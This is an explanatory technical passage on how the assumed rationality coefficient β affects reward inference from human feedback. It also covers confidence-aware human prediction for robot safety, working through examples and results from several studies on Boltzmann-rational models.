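| Assumed β̂ | Odds that the person prefers the first option |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 to 1 in favour |
| 1.39 | 6.9 to 1 in favour |
| 3.3 | about even |
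| 5 | 23 to 1 against |

Someone who prefers the first option and has β = 1.39 would pick it 80% of the time, so the second row is correct. An observer who assumes β̂ = 5 expects a person with a preference to make a mistake about once in 150 choices. Two mistakes in ten therefore outweigh the eight correct choices, and the observer concludes that the person is choosing at random.

In both examples, the observer's list contains rewards of only one size. If it also contained (0.28, 0), an observer with β̂ = 5 could explain the 8 choices out of 10.

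### Fitting the coefficient first

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong β̂ with simulated people on a grid of 100 squares in four colours. The reward is a unit-length vector with one number per colour, so an error in β̂ can't change the reward's scale. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing when the robot should stop on its planned route.

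In the calibration phase, a simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, and the researchers fitted β̂ to this feedback by maximum likelihood. The person then gave five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward. The researchers computed a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards, averaged the candidates, and found the best policy for the average. They scored this policy by its regret, scaled so that 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random.

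When the feedback was very noisy, so that the default of β̂ = 1 was too high, the fitted β̂ gave much lower regret than the default. It did about as well as the true coefficient, which makes sense because the average error in the fitted values was only about 0.05. Using the default did little harm when it was too low.

The default did look worse in those cases when the researchers compared the inferred reward values with the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constants that can be added to a reward without changing behaviour. Another likely reason is that a low β̂ leaves many candidate rewards plausible, and the average of many unit-length vectors is shorter than any of them. In the 6-out-of-10 example, the average reward is (0.69, 0.31) with β̂ = 0.4 and almost exactly (1, 0) with β̂ = 5, but the best option is the same under both.

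### Three propositions about guessing too high

Ghosal and colleagues support the experiments with three short propositions.

**Perfect choosers.** Even if the person always chooses perfectly, maximum likelihood can select the wrong reward at every positive β̂. Suppose the true reward for two options is (0.8, 0.6) and the other candidate is (1, 0), which also has unit length. A perfect chooser always picks the first option, and (1, 0) makes this choice more probable at every positive β̂ because the gap between its two values is larger. The observer therefore identifies the best option but infers the wrong reward. The claim that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every β̂, which would make a low guess harmless even for a very careful person, rests on a proof that leaves out the denominator of the choice rule.

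**Confidence.** The observer tends to become more certain as β̂ grows, but certainty can fall along the way. At β̂ = 0, the choices carry no information and the belief stays at the prior. As β̂ grows without limit, the observer rules out every reward under which the person's choice wasn't the best. The proof covers only these two extremes. In the table above, the observer is fairly sure at β̂ = 1.39, undecided at 3.3 and sure of the wrong answer at 5.

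If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̂ℓ), where ℓ is the reward lost through the mistake. When ℓ = 1, this upper bound is 0.67 for β̂ = 0.4 and 0.007 for β̂ = 5.

The limit on mistakes explains most of the asymmetry. An observer who overestimates β treats every mistake as strong evidence against the true reward, while one who underestimates β treats good choices as weak evidence, which more choices can make up for. If a person with β = 5 picks the better of the two options in the first example ten times out of ten, an observer who assumes β̂ = 0.4 gives odds of 55 to 1 for the correct reward. The observer favors the right reward, but with far too little confidence.

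### How far to trust the advice to guess low

Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when no accurate estimate is available. This advice has limits, but it is sensible for an observer who has little data and, like theirs, will act on the average of the candidate rewards.

Whether a β̂ counts as low depends on the size of the candidate rewards. A β̂ of 1 was often harmless in these experiments because the rewards had unit length. If the candidate rewards were in the hundreds, the same β̂ would describe a nearly perfect chooser.

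With more data, assuming too low a rationality level can also permanently distort the inferred reward if the reward has a maximum size. In the earlier example with three options, this made the middle option seem no better than the worst. The simulated robots of Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also performed poorly when they treated experts as novices.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested different values of β̂, the assumed rationality level, with different amounts of data. Their method, QVIRL, approximates the probability distribution over Q* by a Gaussian and computes the reward from it. It uses a fixed prior on the rewards and needs the observer to supply β̂. They chose four values of β that gave clearly different behaviour on small grids, from random moves to nearly perfect ones. They then trained QVIRL on every pairing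 of assumed β̂ and expert β, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds for each.

In this experiment, the method was scored by how much less probability it gave to the truly best action than the expert did. When data were scarce, assuming a rationality level β̂ below the true value worked best, even better than assuming the true value. Over the whole experiment, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

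It is a little surprising that a wrong value beat the right one, because on average no observer can predict a person's choices better than one with the right prior, the right coefficient and an exact calculation. The advantage of underestimating probably comes from the Gaussian approximation or from the measure, which is based only on the best action and not on what the expert did. The experiment therefore supports guessing low with this method more than it supports guessing low in general.

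### People with systematic biases

Real people's choices are biased as well as noisy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three biases and chose noisily, with β = 1, according to their own distorted values. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily. People with an "extremal" bias cared mainly about the most intense moment of a trip. The third bias was optimism or pessimism, which made people overestimate or underestimate the chance of good outcomes. The observer didn't know about the bias and could only adjust β̂.

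Fitting β̂ gave lower regret than the default of 1 for myopia and the extremal bias, but not for optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 for an observer who knew the exact bias. The uncertainties were around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, but made little difference with myopic stops.

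A low β̂ describes a myopic person fairly well because they give little weight to a goal on the far side of the grid, so their moves look careless when judged by the full reward. The best-fitting β̂ was also nearly the same whatever the myopic person's reward was, so a value the researchers calibrated on one reward carried over to others. For optimists, the best-fitting β̂ varied more from one reward to the next.

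The noisy model can fit behaviour well even when the reward can't be identified. For extremely myopic people, with a discount factor of 0.1, it could match the behaviour closely with a stable β̂, but nearly every candidate reward matched equally well. For extreme optimists and pessimists, no reward fitted well, and all of them fitted about equally. In both cases, the observer could barely distinguish between rewards from the behaviour, whatever the value of β̂.

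Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much reward inference suffers when an observer assumes the wrong kind of irrationality and when it assumes the right kind but the wrong amount. They simulated eight kinds, including noisy choice, three versions of myopia, and loss aversion, on 20 small random decision problems with 64 candidate rewards each. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score log 64, or 4.16.

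When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, with β̂ = 10, its log loss was often much higher than with the correct model, and could be higher than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. This can happen because an overconfident observer can give the truth a tiny probability, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a log loss of 6.9.

In a grid example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who treats them as noisy concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, or more.

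Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength gave better scores than the noisy model in many but not all cases. Even assuming the wrong version of myopia did better than assuming none. Chan and colleagues conclude that a rough model of the bias may be good enough.

The comparison puts the noisy model at somewhat of a disadvantage because its coefficient was fixed at 10. Rewards in these problems add up over many steps, so β̂ = 10 describes someone who rarely makes a mistake that loses much reward. The damage therefore comes from both assuming the wrong kind of bias and overestimating rationality. Results from Ghosal and colleagues suggest that fitting β̂ would have removed much of the damage for myopic people but little of it for optimists.

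Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help an observer who models it correctly. They simulated a driver with one of four rewards, so an observer guessing at random would score 1.39, and lower scores are better. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way whatever speed they preferred, and the observer scored 1.38. Drivers who planned five and three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their preferences, and the scores fell to 0.82 and 0.69.

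### When small errors in the model stay small

No model of a person is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model might not give a nearly correct reward, and they give a condition under which it does.

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, which is 0 if they are the same and grows as they differ. The negative theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a person who would be most likely to produce exactly those data and whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as you like. Yet the squared distance between this person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

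In one example, a person makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. They behave as the observer's model predicts, except that if their reward parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in one narrow band. If the band is 10⁻¹² wide, this changes only about one choice in a thousand. But if the observed choice falls in the band, it is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. An observer who doesn't know about the band interprets the choice using that model and may infer a parameter near 1.

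Nobody behaves like this, as Hong and colleagues point out. Their positive theorem rules out such people by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ. Roughly, it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, so it has a single peak and no sudden spikes. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ̂ is the estimate from the assumed model, θ* is the true reward, and D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the states that the person visits. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

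They also limit D itself for two biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̂, then D is at most

2|A|R|γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. This is a loose limit. With four actions, R = 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it comes to 7.3, which is more than the divergence for an observer who gives a probability of one in a thousand to something that always happens. So the formula only guarantees much for very small errors or short horizons.

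The positive result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who showed that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data under the correct model. This assumption rules out moving huge amounts of reward between steps, which caused the failure in the earlier example.

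The error measure also counts a change of scale as an error, although rescaling the reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. The theorem therefore concerns the reward values, and a robot that only maximises the reward could do much better than the limit suggests or, in a new environment, much worse.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the divergence between the observer's model of the person and the person's actual behavior. They simulated people who underestimated how slippery a grid was, myopic people, and pilots in a Moon-landing game who misjudged their engines or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing the game, many of whom didn't allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players and gradually mixed it into the observer's model, and the estimate of the reward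 improved as the model became more like the players. In each experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The estimate may be more sensitive to a wrong model when the reward has many parameters.

### Noise that differs between kinds of feedback

People find some kinds of feedback harder to give than others, so using one coefficient for all of them can mislead an observer even if it is right on average. For example, with the earlier candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1), a person might have β = 0.1 when steering and β = 10 when comparing. They steer towards the second option 6 times out of 10, then pick the first option in two direct comparisons. With the correct coefficients, the steering adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the log-odds of the second reward and the comparisons add 2 × 10 = 20 to those of the first, so the first reward is almost certainly right. With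 β̂ = 1 for both, the steering and the comparisons each contribute 2 and cancel, so the observer is undecided.

The coefficient β also affects which question a robot should ask. Ghosal and colleagues had the robot choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty about the reward. They found that even when a person has the same β for every type of feedback, the best type depends on β, with comparisons more informative for noisy people and demonstrations more informative for careful ones.

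They explain this with a toy problem, and a simpler version shows the effect. Suppose a person cares about either coffee or tea but not both, and either likes it or hates it. These four possible rewards are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. The person can make one of 20 possible changes to an office menu. Adding coffee is worth 1 to someone who likes coffee and −1 to someone who hates it, and removing coffee has the opposite value. The same goes for tea, and the other 16 changes are worth 0 to everyone. A demonstration is a free choice among all 20 changes, and a comparison is a choice between adding and removing coffee.

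| β | Information from one demonstration | Information from one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 2 | 0.35 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 0.50 bits |

A noisy person who picks freely usually chooses one of the 16 irrelevant changes, which reveals nothing. The comparison removes those options. A careful person's free pick reveals nearly everything at once, while the comparison is wasted half the time because the person doesn't care about coffee.

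A common approach in robotics is to learn a reward from demonstrations first and then refine it with comparisons. By this reasoning, the approach suits careful demonstrators, but a robot that uses it with a clumsy one wastes its initial requests for demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the two uses of β̂ separately, giving the robot either the correct coefficients or the default for choosing questions, and likewise for interpreting the answers. In one test, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values to choose questions mattered most, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. In another test, the true coefficients were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in the same order, and the default was 10. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations either way, but interpreting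 the answers with β̂ = 10 made its inference inaccurate. When the default was again 10 but comparisons were the most reliable, using the correct values mattered for both choosing questions and interpreting answers.

The first of these tests shows that underestimating rationality can be harmful. An underestimate does little harm when the observer interprets answers, but a robot that underestimates people's skill at comparisons will ask them for a kind of feedback they are worse at giving.

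The same researchers tested this with seven people, aged 21 to 58. The screen showed a reward for each colour, and the participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β̂ for each kind of feedback on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each reward held out, for a total of 35 trials.

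| Feedback | Effect of fitting β̂ instead of assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between them | much lower regret | 0.0001 |

For comparisons, setting β̂ = 1 underestimated β but did no measurable harm. The largest gain came when the robot could choose, which fits the simulations.

Seven people is a small sample, and five trials from one person aren't independent. If the test treated all 35 trials as independent, the p-values are too small.

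### Estimating β while a robot moves

In the experiments so far, β̂ helps an observer infer what a person wants. A robot that shares a room with people can also use β̂ to predict where they will go next. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) estimates β continuously for this purpose. It takes the person's reward as given and treats a low β as a sign that the prediction model is failing.

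The robot is a small drone flying past a person who is walking to a known goal. The reward is minus the distance walked, so the rationality coefficient β is measured in units of 1/metre. Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal and can take a one-metre step in any of eight directions. A step straight ahead is 0.35 metres better than a step at 45 degrees. With β = 10, the straight step has a probability of 94% and each 45-degree step has a probability of 3%. With β = 0.05, each of the eight directions has a probability of about 12 or 13%.

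The drone starts with a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. If it considered only these two values, one straight step would multiply the odds for β = 10 by 7.2, and one 45-degree step would divide them by 4.6. A couple of unexpected steps can therefore turn a narrow prediction into a broad one. Between updates, the drone moves its belief slightly back towards equal probabilities, so old evidence counts for less and it can recover its confidence. It can also estimate β and the person's goal together, which is possible because different goals make people walk in different directions.

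Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which had to plan a route with a collision probability below 1%. They compared a drone that estimated β with drones that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, didn't come as close to people as the other two did, and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. The experiment measured the smallest distance and the travel time, not collision rates.

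Underestimating β makes a planner more cautious only if its safety rule requires more caution when predictions are less certain. The drone that used a fixed low β came closer to people at the spill, possibly because a very broad prediction spreads the probability too thinly. The room was 3.66 metres square, and a collision meant flying within a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that they were in any given square of that size would be 0.7%, which is under the 1% limit. The drone's extra margin for its own flying errors would raise this figure.

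*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports collisions. The robot is a car that merges into a roundabout or changes lane near a human driver. A safety monitor computes the set of positions from which the other car could cause a collision whatever the robot did, and takes control when the robot reaches the edge of that set. If the monitor accounted for every move the driver could physically make, it would intervene constantly. It therefore ignores moves with a probability below 0.001 under a model in which the driver either leads or gives way. The driver's role and β (0.1, 1 or 20) are estimated during the interaction.

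When the driver behaves as the model predicts, high values of β gain probability and the monitor ignores many moves. When the driver does something else, most of the probability shifts to β = 0.1, all the moves become about equally likely, and the monitor guards against nearly everything again. This works only if the list of possible moves is short, because 2,000 equally likely moves would each fall below the threshold and be ignored.

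They ran 20 simulated encounters for each combination of driver and monitor. The override rate measures how often the monitor took the wheel. These are the roundabout results:

| Simulated driver | Override rate, guarding against everything | Override rate, estimating β | Robot's gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |

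Neither monitor had any collisions. Without the estimate of β, and with complete trust in the model, the monitor took the wheel only 11.3 times on the same scale with the distracted driver, and five of 20 encounters (25%) ended in a collision, compared with none of 20 with β. The difference is probably real, but a monitor with no collisions in 20 encounters could still have a true collision rate of over 10%.

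The distracted driver held the controls constant, so the behaviour was almost perfectly regular. The monitor's estimate of β was low only because that behaviour didn't match the assumed goals. The low estimate is enough for safety, but it is a poor measure of the driver's skill.

A poor model can also make the estimate of β too low for a driver who is perfectly cooperative. In another test, the monitor estimated β but assumed that drivers ignore the robot. A driver who made room for the robot then looked irrational, and the monitor took control 24.7 times, about as often as if it had guarded against everything. There were no collisions, but the full model improved the robot's reward by 29%.

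Later work mostly makes these estimates faster or finer. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same kind of filter to adjust the region that a robot must avoid. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues keep a joint belief over each walker's goal and β. They predict paths by drawing many pairs of goal and β from this belief and simulating a walk for each pair in parallel on a graphics processor. This gives new predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They used it to steer a real robot among several people.

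Lu and colleagues use β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which can't be compared directly with the 10 that Fisac and colleagues used for a confident prediction. Lu and colleagues base the reward on squared distance, so their β is per square metre rather than per metre. For the walker 5 metres from the goal, the squared distance remaining after a 45-degree step is 2.9 square metres greater than after a straight one. The 45-degree step is 1.2% as likely as the straight step with β = 1.5 per square metre, and 3% as likely with β = 10 per metre, so the β of 1.5 describes the more predictable person.
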